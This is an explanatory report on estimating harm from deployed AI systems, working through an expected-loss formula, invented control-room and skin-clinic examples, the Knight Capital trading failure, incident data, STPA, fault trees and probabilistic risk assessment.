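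Permissions and safeguards matter just as much in industry. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written from the safety unit of the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes AI that shuts down equipment itself, AI that looks for faults in other safety equipment and AI that helps staff handle a flood of alarms. The same error rate would mean a different risk in each role. The paper criticises assessments that test an AI's predictions in laboratory-like conditions, away from the site's barriers and routines, and assessments that rely on a person as the final barrier because they assume oversight is feasible. Even a realistic test at one site can't show the effects of a common-cause failure.

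### Capability thresholds

AI developers also use test results to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Their safety frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specific measures. For example, a developer might tighten security or withhold a model if tests show that it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon.

Ziosi and colleagues explain that these thresholds are used as proxies for risk but don't specify how likely or severe the harm would be. US aviation guidance, by contrast, sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Some AI frameworks do connect capabilities to scenarios of harm, but these scenarios mainly show that the harm is possible. They often leave out circumstances that make it more or less likely, such as who might want to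 misuse the model.

Thresholds can still be a sensible trigger for precautions, because a developer can measure a capability before release, when it doesn't yet know who will use the model or for what. But they are of little help to the water company, because a model below every threshold could still misread a reservoir level, and one above the threshold for cyberattacks might schedule pumps well. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, separates tests of whether a model can support cyberattacks from research into how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to them. An operator needs the results of both to estimate the harm from an attack.

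Developers also often report marginal risk, meaning the change in risk relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers compare a model with human performance, and others with their previous model or a competitor's. None of these baselines is the harm that the operator would expect without the AI. Comparing each model only with the last can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 5%, the total increase would be 63%.

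### Why model tests are still useful

Model tests are repeatable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could re-examine a widely reported result because the original researchers had released their cases. Tests are also cheap to run. The language model in the Kenyan trial cost an average of $0.04 per patient, so 10,000 test cases at that price would cost $400, not counting the time experts spend writing the cases and checking the answers. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. An operator can also test every supplier's product on the same cases, including emergencies too dangerous to try out on patients.

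Estimating any pathway from model to outcome also requires the AI's error rate on a given kind of case. In the Oxford trial, the models scored 94.9% at identifying the conditions when they had all the details. Someone who saw only the results for people using the models might have concluded that those people needed a more knowledgeable model, when much of the accuracy was lost in the conversation between person and model.

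### What a test must report

An operator can use a test result as an input to a pathway only if they know exactly what the number describes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues re-examined the finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, understated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They gave the four cases behind that figure to six other models in different formats. The models understated the urgency 17% of the time with the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D and did not allow the models to ask questions. The figure was 50% when the cases were written as patients' messages and the models answered in their own words, and 21% when the models answered the same messages with one letter.

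All the free-text answers counted as errors recommended care the same day, but the scoring recorded this as "within 24–48 hours". Many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high, but the scale had no option for conditional advice. Four cases are too few to establish any model's error rate, and the experiment can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring. It does show that an error rate means little unless the testers describe how they obtained it.

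A usable test report should therefore include:

- **The configuration.** This covers the model version, instructions, tools, data sources, filters and settings, along with the date of the test.
- **Results for each type of case.** Each figure needs the number of cases behind it, because a few dozen cases can't establish that an error is rare.
- **The direction of the errors.** For the advice line, this means separate counts of missed emergencies and needless hospital visits.
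- **Consistency.** The report should show how much the results change with the wording, the answer format and repeated runs. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, measure consistency across repeated runs alongside accuracy and safety.
- **The scoring method.** In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the two AI models that scored the free-text answers disagreed on 11.5% of them. A doctor who reviewed 15 contested answers agreed with the answer key's level of urgency in only six.
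- **The users.** The report should say whether people used the AI during the test, who they were and what they did with its output.

An operator can apply a test's results to its own mix of cases if they are reported separately for each type of case. If another hospital's advice line receives 2,000 emergencies in 10,000 calls, it can expect System A to miss 40 of them and System B to miss 400, provided that its emergencies resemble those in the test. It couldn't have worked this out from the overall error rate of 3%. The hospital would still need to find out how many callers follow the bad advice and what happens to those who do.

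## How is expected harm calculated when an AI system fails?

### Three factors

The hospital with the advice line can use a short formula to get from its AI's error rate to the expected harm. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Vishal Srivastava and Tanmay Sah write the expected loss from one decision as

E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P stands for a probability, E for an average and the vertical bar for "given".

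- P(F) is the probability that the AI fails (F) in one decision.
- P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm (H) at automation level A.
- E[S | H] is the average severity (S) of the harm when there is any.

The automation level is a score from 0 to 1. Srivastava and Sah rate who makes the decision, how hard it is for staff to override the AI and how slowly staff detect its failures. They use the highest rating as the score, because one weak point is enough to let a failure through. A tool that needs a person's approval would get 0.5 for decision authority, but if staff usually noticed its mistakes too late, its overall score could be 0.9. The score doesn't measure how many failures cause harm. Srivastava and Sah don't specify how the two are related, so each operator has to measure P(H | F, A) for its own setup.

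Severity can be split further. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the debt they would lose and the amount owed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts this to AI that takes actions, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius". If one AI sets a single infusion pump wrongly and another copies the same wrong setting to 400 pumps, the mistake is the same, but the second has a far larger blast radius.

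For harms without a natural unit, Srivastava replaces the average severity with the probability that a harm reaches a stated level of severity. If 100 failures a year each have a 2% chance of causing harm, and 5% of those harms include a serious injury, the operator can expect 0.1 serious injuries a year, or one every ten years.

### Why the product is exact

The formula assumes that harm occurs only after a failure and that the level of automation does not change the failure rate. The proof has three steps.

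1. A decision either causes harm or costs nothing. The average loss is therefore the probability of harm multiplied by the average severity: E[loss] = P(H) × E[S | H].
2. Harm can follow a failure or a correct output, so P(H) = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) + P(not F | A) × P(H | not F, A). If harm occurs only after a failure, everything after the plus sign is zero.
3. If automation does not change the failure rate, P(F | A) is the same as P(F). This leaves P(H) = P(F) × P(H | F, A), and putting that into the equation from step 1 gives the formula.

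It is easier to see why this works with counts instead of probabilities:

(failures ÷ decisions) × (harms ÷ failures) × (total loss ÷ harms) = total loss ÷ decisions

Expected harm per decision is the probability that the system fails multiplied by the average harm per failure. If an analyst has counted every failure and all the harm in a set of decisions, this product must equal the average harm per decision, provided that correct outputs caused no harm. The number of failures cancels out in the multiplication. The result follows from arithmetic and does not explain how often AI systems fail.

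The assumption about automation is doubtful. Srivastava and Sah themselves point out that an automated system may handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases, or that its owner may test it more thoroughly. Measuring the failure rate at the level of automation the operator plans to use avoids this problem. In his later work, Srivastava drops the assumption and measures all three factors for one configured system. Doing so also allows severity to change with automation. For example, a person who carries out a bad switching plan by hand may notice trouble after the first switch, whereas an automatic system may complete the whole plan.

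### A control room with and without review

The following example is invented. An AI assistant in a grid control room makes 20,000 switching recommendations a year, about 55 a day. Of these, 0.5%, or 100 a year, are unsafe. If staff review every recommendation, 2% of the unsafe ones cause harm. If the system executes them automatically, 20% do. Each harmful event costs £150,000 on average, and the baseline is £400,000 a year.

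| Arrangement | Unsafe recommendations | Share that cause harm | Harmful events per year | Expected harm per year | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review | 100 | 2% | 2 | £300,000 | −£100,000 |
| Automatic execution | 100 | 20% | 20 | £3,000,000 | +£2,600,000 |
| Automatic execution, half the error rate | 50 | 20% | 10 | £1,500,000 | +£1,100,000 |

The same model, with the same test score, is slightly better than the baseline under review and far worse than it under automatic execution.

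Suppose the operator has already switched to automatic execution and wants to reduce the harm. A new model with half the error rate would save £1.5 million a year, while restoring review would save £2.7 million. To save as much through accuracy alone, the new model would have to reduce unsafe recommendations from 100 a year to 10. Even matching the baseline would require reducing them to about 13.

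Halving any factor halves the expected harm. Review reduces it more in this example because it cuts the share of failures that cause harm to a tenth, but review isn't always the better investment. As with the water company's safeguards, each improvement also changes the value of the other. Halving the error rate saves £1.5 million under automatic execution but only £150,000 once staff review the recommendations. Srivastava and Sah derive a general rule from this, that an organisation should divide its budget so that the last pound spent on the model removes as much expected loss as the last pound spent on controls. They believe that organisations now spend too much on the model, although they present no spending data.

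The decision should also account for the cost of review. Review is worth paying for up to £2.7 million a year, or £135 per recommendation, compared with automatic execution. But using the assistant with review is only slightly better than the baseline. If 3% of unsafe recommendations caused harm instead of 2%, the expected harm would be £450,000 and the operator would do better without the assistant. Staff could plausibly slip this much, since they would see 199 safe recommendations for every unsafe one.

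That 2% is hard to measure directly because harmful events are rare. Srivastava and Sah suggest measuring how often someone or something carries out a bad output, which an operator can observe from approvals, overrides and the time it takes to stop the system. They prove that this rate equals P(H | F, A) if every bad output that is carried out causes harm. That condition doesn't hold in the control room, where the automatic system carries out all 100 unsafe recommendations but only 20 cause harm, perhaps because the others involve lines that never come under strain. An operator that used this rate would get £15 million instead of £3 million, though the figure is still useful as an upper limit.

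### Numbers from different populations

Operators will rarely have all three factors from one set of decisions. They are more likely to take the failure rate from a supplier's test, the effect of review from a staff exercise and the severity from past accidents. The counts of failures and harms then no longer cancel when the factors are multiplied, so the product can be badly wrong even if each factor is correct for the cases used to estimate it.

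Suppose that the control room's year, with staff review, divides into ordinary and stormy days:

| | Ordinary days | Stormy days | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Unsafe recommendations | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Share that cause harm | 1% | 2.25% | 2% |
| Average severity | £60,000 | £160,000 | £150,000 |
| **Expected harm** | **£12,000** | **£288,000** | **£300,000** |

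Storms make the assistant less reliable, the staff busier and mistakes more expensive. Suppose the operator knows the failure rate for the whole year but tests its staff in an exercise based on an ordinary day, and also takes the severity from ordinary days. It would calculate 100 × 1% × £60,000 = £60,000, a fifth of the true figure.

Mismatched definitions can also make the estimate too high. A supplier might count every departure from the specification as a failure, including a missing unit or a badly formatted table, and report a failure rate of 2%. If the operator multiplied this by the 2% of *unsafe* recommendations that cause harm, it would estimate eight harmful events and £1.2 million of harm a year, four times the correct figures.

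An example from Srivastava and Sah has a similar problem. A lender's AI handles 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures cause harm, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% do, for a loss of $225,000. In the example, staff catch 85% of all failures even though they review only approvals above $10,000. This is possible only if at least 85% of the failures are in those larger approvals.

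The best protection is to track the same set of decisions from recommendation to outcome. The control room would log every recommendation, identify the unsafe ones and record which of them staff rejected and which caused harm. If it can't do this, it can at least calculate the product separately for each type of day, as in the table, and add up the results. Srivastava and Sah also recommend logging near misses, the failures that staff catch in time, because without them nobody can tell whether harm was avoided because the model was reliable or because staff caught its failures.

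### Evidence from 203 financial incidents

The control-room example assumes that automatic execution makes a failure ten times as likely to cause harm. Srivastava looked for evidence of such an effect in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm and near-harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI*, a finance-focused version of the work, covers 203 incidents from 1998 to 2025. Failures in highly automated systems were 5.76 times as likely to cause harm as failures in systems that people supervised. If automation made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 1.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.53 to 8.37, so the data are compatible with both a modest effect and a very large one.

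The reports in the database don't come with an automation score, so the analysis assigned the levels by keyword coding, which uses a fixed rule to sort reports by the words in them. A report that contains "autonomous", for example, might count as high automation, and one that mentions an employee's approval as low. Anyone can repeat the coding and get the same result, but the rule can be consistently wrong. A reporter may call a system automated without knowing that a clerk approved each decision. Reporters may also be more likely to stress that a machine acted alone when someone has lost money, which would link automation to harm in the reports even if no real link existed.

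It can be equally hard to tell whether an incident caused any harm. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which studied a different set of incidents, coders assumed the worst when a report left this open. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered greatly. This is a reasonable way to map possible harms, but it would inflate an estimate of how many failures cause harm.

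We could not calculate a failure rate from these reports even if they were all coded perfectly, because the database does not record the decisions that went well. The 203 incidents could have come from a million decisions or a billion, and the failure rate would be 1,000 times higher in the first case.

Underreporting also distorts the comparison between high and low automation. Suppose that a database recorded every harmful failure in the control room but only one in ten harmless ones. With staff review, it would record 2 harmful and 9.8 harmless failures in an average year, so 17% of the recorded failures would be harmful. With automatic execution, it would record 20 harmful and 8 harmless failures, so 71% would be harmful. The harmful share would appear 4.2 times as high with automatic execution as with staff review, although it is actually 10 times as high. Uneven reporting could raise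 or lower this ratio.

The 5.76-fold ratio is therefore modest evidence that automation and harm go together in reported cases. An operator shouldn't multiply its own 2% by that ratio. In their more general paper, Srivastava and Sah treat the question as unsettled and leave empirical tests to future work. They call for more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with low automation. They want experts instead of keywords to determine the automation level, and they want to know how many deployments the incidents came from. McLemore and Mihov instead relate banks' AI investments to their operational losses. They find that AI raises these losses more at banks with weaker risk management, which fits the idea that controls matter as well as models.

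### Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight Capital, a US stockbroker whose automated trading system ran out of control on 1 August 2012. The software was conventional code, not AI, but an AI system that places orders could fail in the same way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later moved the function that signalled to the program that an order was complete, without retesting the program. When the market opened, a setting that Knight had reused for the new code activated the old program, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests.

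Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of shares it didn't want and lost over $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty.

Several safeguards could have stopped the failure from becoming a disaster. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure to halt the router when it malfunctioned. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff could see the unwanted positions building up at the opening. The account that held them had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the same error on those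 servers.

No person could have reviewed millions of orders in 45 minutes, but a simple program could have counted orders in and orders out. Knight lacked that check, which shows that an operator doesn't always have to choose between speed and control. Knight lost more than $10 million a minute on average. If the loss had grown evenly, an automatic halt after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. The speed of the response therefore affected the severity of the harm as well as its probability.

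Knight Capital's loss is a good example of harm from a system failure, but a poor basis for estimating how likely failure is. Srivastava and Sah start from the loss of $440 million, assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and use their automation score of 0.9 as the probability that a failure causes harm. They then solve for P(F), the probability of failure, and get about 98%. A single loss can't support that estimate, which would have been 49% if they had assumed a maximum of $1 billion. The calculation also leaves out every software update that went smoothly. Their estimate that better oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83% rests on the same assumptions. In the finance version, the return on oversight spending at Knight ranges from 0.8 to 11.7 times, depending on the inputs.

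### The event and the period

An analyst could count the Knight failure as one faulty software update, 212 mishandled orders or 4 million unwanted trades. The average loss is then $460 million per update, about $2.2 million per order or $115 per trade. All three averages are correct, but the failure rate and the severity must refer to the same event. Multiplying a failure rate per trade by the loss per update would overstate the expected loss by a factor of 4 million.

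The choice of event also affects how large a risk appears. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares the problem to a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain might mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it rains for about 40% of the day. On the second reading, someone who stays out all day is almost certain to get wet. Similarly, the probability that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm may be tiny, while the probability that some interaction causes harm during the year is high, because the chances add up across people and over time. The AI Act's definition of risk, which also combines probability and severity, leaves the choice of event open.

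The conversion from one interaction to a year is simple if two conditions hold. Each of *n* occasions must have the same probability *p* of causing harm, and the occasions must be independent, which means that harm on one makes harm on another neither more nor less likely. The probability that a single occasion passes without harm is 1 − *p*. The probability that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one harmful event is

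1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the control room with staff review, *p* is 0.5% × 2% = 0.01%. With automatic execution it is 0.5% × 20% = 0.1%.

| Probability of at least one harmful event | One recommendation | One day (55) | One year (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review | 0.01% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Automatic execution | 0.1% | 5.4% | Almost 100% |

A supplier could truthfully describe the reviewed system as 99.99% free of harm, even though the operator should expect a harmful event in most years. Expected harm depends on the average number of harmful events a year, *n* × *p*, which is two, rather than on the 86% chance of at least one. Multiplying 86% by £150,000 gives about £130,000, which is too low because many years contain more than one harmful event.

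Independence is a strong assumption for software, because one faulty update can affect every recommendation until someone notices. Suppose the reviewed system's harmful events come ten at a time, about once in five years. The average annual harm doesn't change, but the probability of any harm in a given year falls from 86% to about 20%, and each year with harm costs £1.5 million. Four years without harm would then be only weak evidence that the fifth will be harmless.

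Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation that makes its system look safest. It could quote the risk per interaction and leave out the number of interactions. It could also collect as little data as possible, then claim that the probability of harm is zero because it has observed none. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for estimates under several interpretations. For an operator, this could mean reporting both the risk per use and the expected number of harmful events per year.

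The period must also be long enough to include the conditions in which most harm occurs. A summer trial in the control room might include no stormy days, which account for £288,000 of the £300,000.

### Harm without a failure

The three-factor product leaves out harm from an AI system that works as intended. The proof assumes this harm is zero, but in practice it can be large, because correct outputs far outnumber failures. Suppose that the control-room assistant, like the first version of GridOptions, does not optimise for voltage. It makes 19,900 recommendations a year that meet every requirement, and one in 10,000 of them lowers the voltage enough to damage customers' equipment. That causes about two harmful events a year, which at £150,000 each cost £300,000, as much as all the failures under staff review. Each of these recommendations is 200 times less likely to cause harm than an unsafe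 one, but there are 199 times as many of them.

Misuse usually needs a separate calculation, because its exposure is the number of attempts rather than the number of recommendations. Suppose people try to misuse the assistant ten times a year, for instance to find out how to cut off a particular factory, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. This gives 0.5 harmful events a year, or £75,000 a year at the same average severity. The operator can add this to the other figures once they are all in pounds per year.

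Some events belong to more than one pathway. An intruder might feed the assistant false data so that it recommends something unsafe, which is both misuse and a failure. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* records whether the most direct cause was human or technical separately from whether the harm was intentional, so a deliberate attack through a technical fault doesn't have to fit one category. An estimate in money does need each event assigned to one pathway, and the operator can do this by checking the pathways in a fixed order. If someone misused the system, the event counts as misuse. If nobody did but the output departed from the requirements, it counts as a failure. Any other harm from the AI counts as harm from intended behaviour.

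Suppose intruders cause 0.2 of the two harmful failures a year under staff review, and the operator has already counted these among its 0.5 misuse events. That leaves 1.8 failures a year without misuse.

| Pathway | Harmful events per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.5 | £75,000 |
| Failure without misuse | 1.8 | £270,000 |
| Intended behaviour | 2.0 | £300,000 |
| **Total** | **4.3** | **£645,000** |

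Simply adding the original figures would have given 4.5 events and £675,000. If the operator didn't know how many misuse events it had already counted elsewhere, it could still give a range, from £600,000 if it had counted them all to £675,000 if it had counted none. Both figures are well above the £400,000 baseline, so including the harm that the product left out would reverse the decision to adopt the assistant, as long as the baseline also includes voltage problems and misuse under the present arrangement.

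An estimate can also count the same money twice within a single event. If the £150,000 for a harmful event already includes a regulator's fine, the fine can't be counted again under legal costs. If it includes everything customers lose, compensating them moves part of that loss to the operator without adding to the total.

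## How can a model's behaviour be traced to outcomes in a complex system?

The control-room example used a single figure, 2%, to represent everything that happens between an unsafe recommendation and a harm. An operator that wants to know where such a figure comes from, or which safeguard would lower it, has to model the people, equipment and routines involved.

### Eight steps from losses to a distribution

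Suppose that a hospital's skin clinic is considering an AI tool that labels photographs of moles as suspicious or harmless. A doctor sees the label, examines the mole and decides whether to remove it for testing. Each year the clinic sees 200 patients with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and at present its doctors wrongly send 12 of them home. These figures, like all the others for this clinic, are invented. An analyst can estimate what the AI would change in eight steps:

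1. Name the losses, such as harm to a patient whose melanoma the hospital treats too late.
2. Map who controls what, including the doctor, the AI and the booking desk, and what information each receives.
3. Find the unsafe actions, such as accepting a "harmless" label without examining the mole.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why someone would take an unsafe action and how it leads to a loss.
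5. Test the AI in those scenarios, for example on photographs of unusual melanomas.
6. Translate the results into parameters, the numbers that a model of the whole clinic needs.
7. Run the model many times with different plausible values.
8. Report the distribution of outcomes, meaning the range of results and how likely each one is.

An analyst who starts from the losses rather than the supplier's test results will see which tests the clinic needs, instead of modelling whatever the supplier measured.

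### From a loss to a scenario with STPA

Analysts can take the first four steps with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed in the late 2000s. They draw the organisation as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person or a machine) acts on something and receives feedback about the result. For example, the doctor controls the patient's treatment and receives feedback that includes the examination and the AI's label.

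The method's handbook, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes, lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. In the skin clinic they might look like this:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The doctor doesn't examine a mole that the AI labels harmless |
| Taking it creates a hazard | The doctor overrules a correct warning |
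| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The doctor checks the label after the patient has gone home |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The doctor stops after one mole, although the patient has three |

Mistakes in timing and duration could be especially hard to prevent when an AI acts faster than the people who supervise it, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

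Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to clinicians who use AI for diagnosis. Their entries can be joined into one path from a loss to a scenario:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | Harm to the patient |
| Hazard | The clinician relies too heavily on the AI |
| Control action | The clinician verifies the AI's diagnosis |
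| Unsafe control action | The clinician doesn't review the diagnosis adequately |
| Loss scenario | The AI's explanation is technically correct, but the clinician thinks about the case differently and misreads it |

In the skin clinic, the tool might label a melanoma "harmless" and highlight its smooth edge as the explanation. The doctor sees nothing wrong with the edge, assumes the tool has also checked the rest of the mole, and sends the patient home.

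Hagiwara and colleagues found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios in this way. They looked only at the interaction between clinician and AI, so a hospital would have to add faulty algorithms and poor data. It would also have to edit the list of losses before pricing them, because the list includes inaccurate diagnoses and lost trust in the AI as well as harm to the patient, and adding them all up would count some harm twice. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of a radiotherapy machine, lists losses that are easier to price: harm to patients, harm to staff or visitors, damaged equipment and damage to the department's reputation.

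The work requires people who know the daily routine. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) lists designers, managers, policymakers, engineers and system operators as the usual participants. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, the team was four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists (who plan radiation doses). They also asked doctors and therapists for feedback. The team began the analysis before the hospital had treated anyone with the new system and continued it through the first year of treatments, using what staff learned.

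An operator may need to repeat the analysis when the supplier updates the model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapted STPA to AI, found that losses from new and changing capabilities recurred across its case studies. Losses involving users who misunderstood what the AI could do were also common.

### Why STPA gives no probabilities

An STPA shows the hospital how a patient could come to harm, but not how often. An action counts as unsafe if it would lead to a hazard in a particular situation under worst-case conditions, so the analysts don't have to estimate how common that situation is. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* describes the result as a list of scenarios that still need assessment, whereas a fault tree can include a probability at each step.

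An advantage of this is that nobody can drop a scenario merely for lack of data. But a hospital that can afford safeguards against only three of the 22 scenarios can't tell from the list which three to choose.

Hagiwara and colleagues used 40 pictures of moles and melanomas to compare two methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced an AI's decision. On average, the two methods agreed on only 13% of the area that at least one of them highlighted. The researchers propose using such disagreement to warn clinicians that an explanation may be unreliable. The proposal is reasonable, but the 13% figure doesn't show how often a misleading explanation leads to a wrong decision, and they leave studies with clinicians to future work.

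### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers in other industries have long used diagrams such as fault trees and event trees to turn scenarios into probabilities. A 1975 US nuclear safety study was the first to use them on a large scale, according to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

In a fault tree, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. For the skin clinic, the tree could be:

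**The doctor sends home a patient with melanoma** if EITHER

- the AI labels the melanoma harmless (10%) AND the doctor accepts the label (30%), OR
- the AI labels the melanoma suspicious (90%) AND the doctor overrules the warning (2%).

The analyst multiplies probabilities joined by AND, as long as each one takes the earlier events into account. The two branches can't both happen to the same mole, so their probabilities can be added:

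0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.030 + 0.018 = 0.048

For 200 patients, this is 9.6 a year, fewer than the 12 whom doctors send home without the AI. If two independent causes could occur together, with probabilities *p* and *q*, the analyst would instead use 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

An event tree runs the other way, from a first failure to its possible endings. The AI wrongly labels 20 melanomas a year as harmless. Suppose that half the patients sent home as a result return soon because the mole has changed:

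- The doctor rejects the label: 14 patients, treated on time.
- The doctor accepts the label: 6 patients.
  - The patient soon returns: 3 patients, treated a few months late.
  - The patient doesn't return soon: 3 patients, treated much later.

The endings differ in severity, so the analyst can assign a separate loss to each one.

Both trees can mislead if two events share a cause. The 30% in the fault tree might come from an exercise in which the clinic put false "harmless" labels on a typical mix of melanomas and counted how many the doctors accepted. But the AI's real mistakes are not a typical mix. Unusual melanomas are harder for both the AI and the doctor:

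| Melanomas | Patients per year | Labelled harmless by the AI | Wrong labels the doctor accepts | Sent home as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 160 | 8 (5%) | 20% | 1.6 |
| Unusual | 40 | 12 (30%) | 70% | 8.4 |
| **All** | **200** | **20 (10%)** | **50%** | **10** |

The doctors accept 30% of the false labels in the exercise but 50% of the false labels the AI actually produces. Including the 3.6 patients whose correct warnings the doctors overrule, the total is therefore 13.6 patients a year rather than the 9.6 estimated from the exercise, which makes the AI worse than the baseline.

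A Bayesian network represents such shared causes directly. It is a diagram of events and conditions, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect under every combination of its causes. Here, arrows run from "unusual melanoma" to both "AI labels it harmless" and "doctor accepts the label", and from those two to "patient sent home". The network can also be used to reason from effects back to causes. If the AI and the doctor have both missed a melanoma, the probability that it was an unusual one is 8.4 ÷ 10 = 84%, although only 20% of melanomas are unusual. A second opinion on unusual moles would therefore be a good safeguard. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) cites as an advantage of these networks that they can combine measurements with expert judgement, which an operator will often need to do.

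The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so to include feedback the analyst needs a model that represents how the clinic changes over time. For example, doctors might trust the AI more after each correct label, check its labels less, notice fewer of its mistakes and so trust it even more.

| Kind of pathway | Suitable method | Example in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Several causes must combine | Fault tree | The AI misses a melanoma and the doctor agrees |
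| One failure has several possible endings | Event tree | The patient returns after weeks or after years |
| Causes share an influence | Bayesian network | Unusual melanomas mislead both AI and doctor |
| Effects change their own causes | STPA, then a simulation over time | Growing trust leads to fewer checks |

### SaferAI's method and probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Two frameworks from 2025 show how to build such models for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Their main application is criminals and states that use language models for cyberattacks:

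1. Choose representative scenarios. Types of attacker, target and method can combine in 560 ways, which the analysts narrow down using past incidents and plausibility.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step succeeds and the damage.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, mainly benchmark scores.
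5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a Bayesian network and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a plausible value for every number, calculates the result and repeats this many times.

The output is a distribution that gives, for example, the probability that cyber damage exceeds a given sum in a year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. For instance, they don't link the number of attackers to an attack's chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

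Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) prioritise breadth over detail in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment, common in nuclear power and aerospace, traces how accidents could happen and estimates their probability and severity. To find hazards, assessors using their method work through the AI's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the ways it can interact with its surroundings and the areas of life it could affect. They take one item at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from an AI that performs a task poorly as well as harm from one that competently does the wrong thing.

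The assessors then trace pathways forwards from the AI and backwards from the harm. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, with the upper limit often ten times the lower, because they see no basis for precise probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this as "a mediocre answer to the right question". Murray and colleagues consider the approach systematic but warn that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

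| | SaferAI's method | Probabilistic risk assessment for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Attack scenarios, past incidents, benchmark scores and expert estimates | The AI's properties, test results, theoretical models and assessors' judgement |
| Puts out | A distribution of harm over a period | A report card of risk levels, with reasons and assumptions |
| Serves | People who set risk thresholds, choose defences or decide which tests to run | AI developers, evaluators and regulators |

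An operator could use the broad approach to decide which pathways deserve a detailed model, but its bands are too wide for the final decision. A band from 10 to 100 patients a year would include both 12 and 13.6, so the skin clinic couldn't tell whether the AI was better than the baseline.

Both frameworks address risks from advanced AI to society, so an operator has to adapt them. It should assess its own configured system instead of a general-purpose model. Its baseline must include its own staff's mistakes, not only attacks carried out without AI. For ordinary failures, it should replace the number of attackers and attempts with its exposure, such as 200 melanomas a year. It also needs a severity scale that distinguishes an injury from a death, whereas the scale Wisakanto and colleagues use runs up to global catastrophe. The method must also allow AI to lower the estimates as well as raise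 them, because an operator may adopt AI to reduce errors.

Murray and colleagues point out that splitting a model into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate but can leave out routes to the same outcome. They avoid splitting a step when they already have data on its overall result. If the clinic had reliable records of how many melanomas the doctor and the AI miss together, it should calculate the total from those records and keep the detailed model for choosing safeguards.

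### Turning a test result into a system parameter

The weakest step is usually translating a test result into a parameter. In the supplier's test, the AI labelled 10% of melanomas as harmless, but the clinic needs to know how many patients with melanoma its doctors will send home. To connect the two figures, the clinic has to make assumptions about the cases, the people and the conditions.

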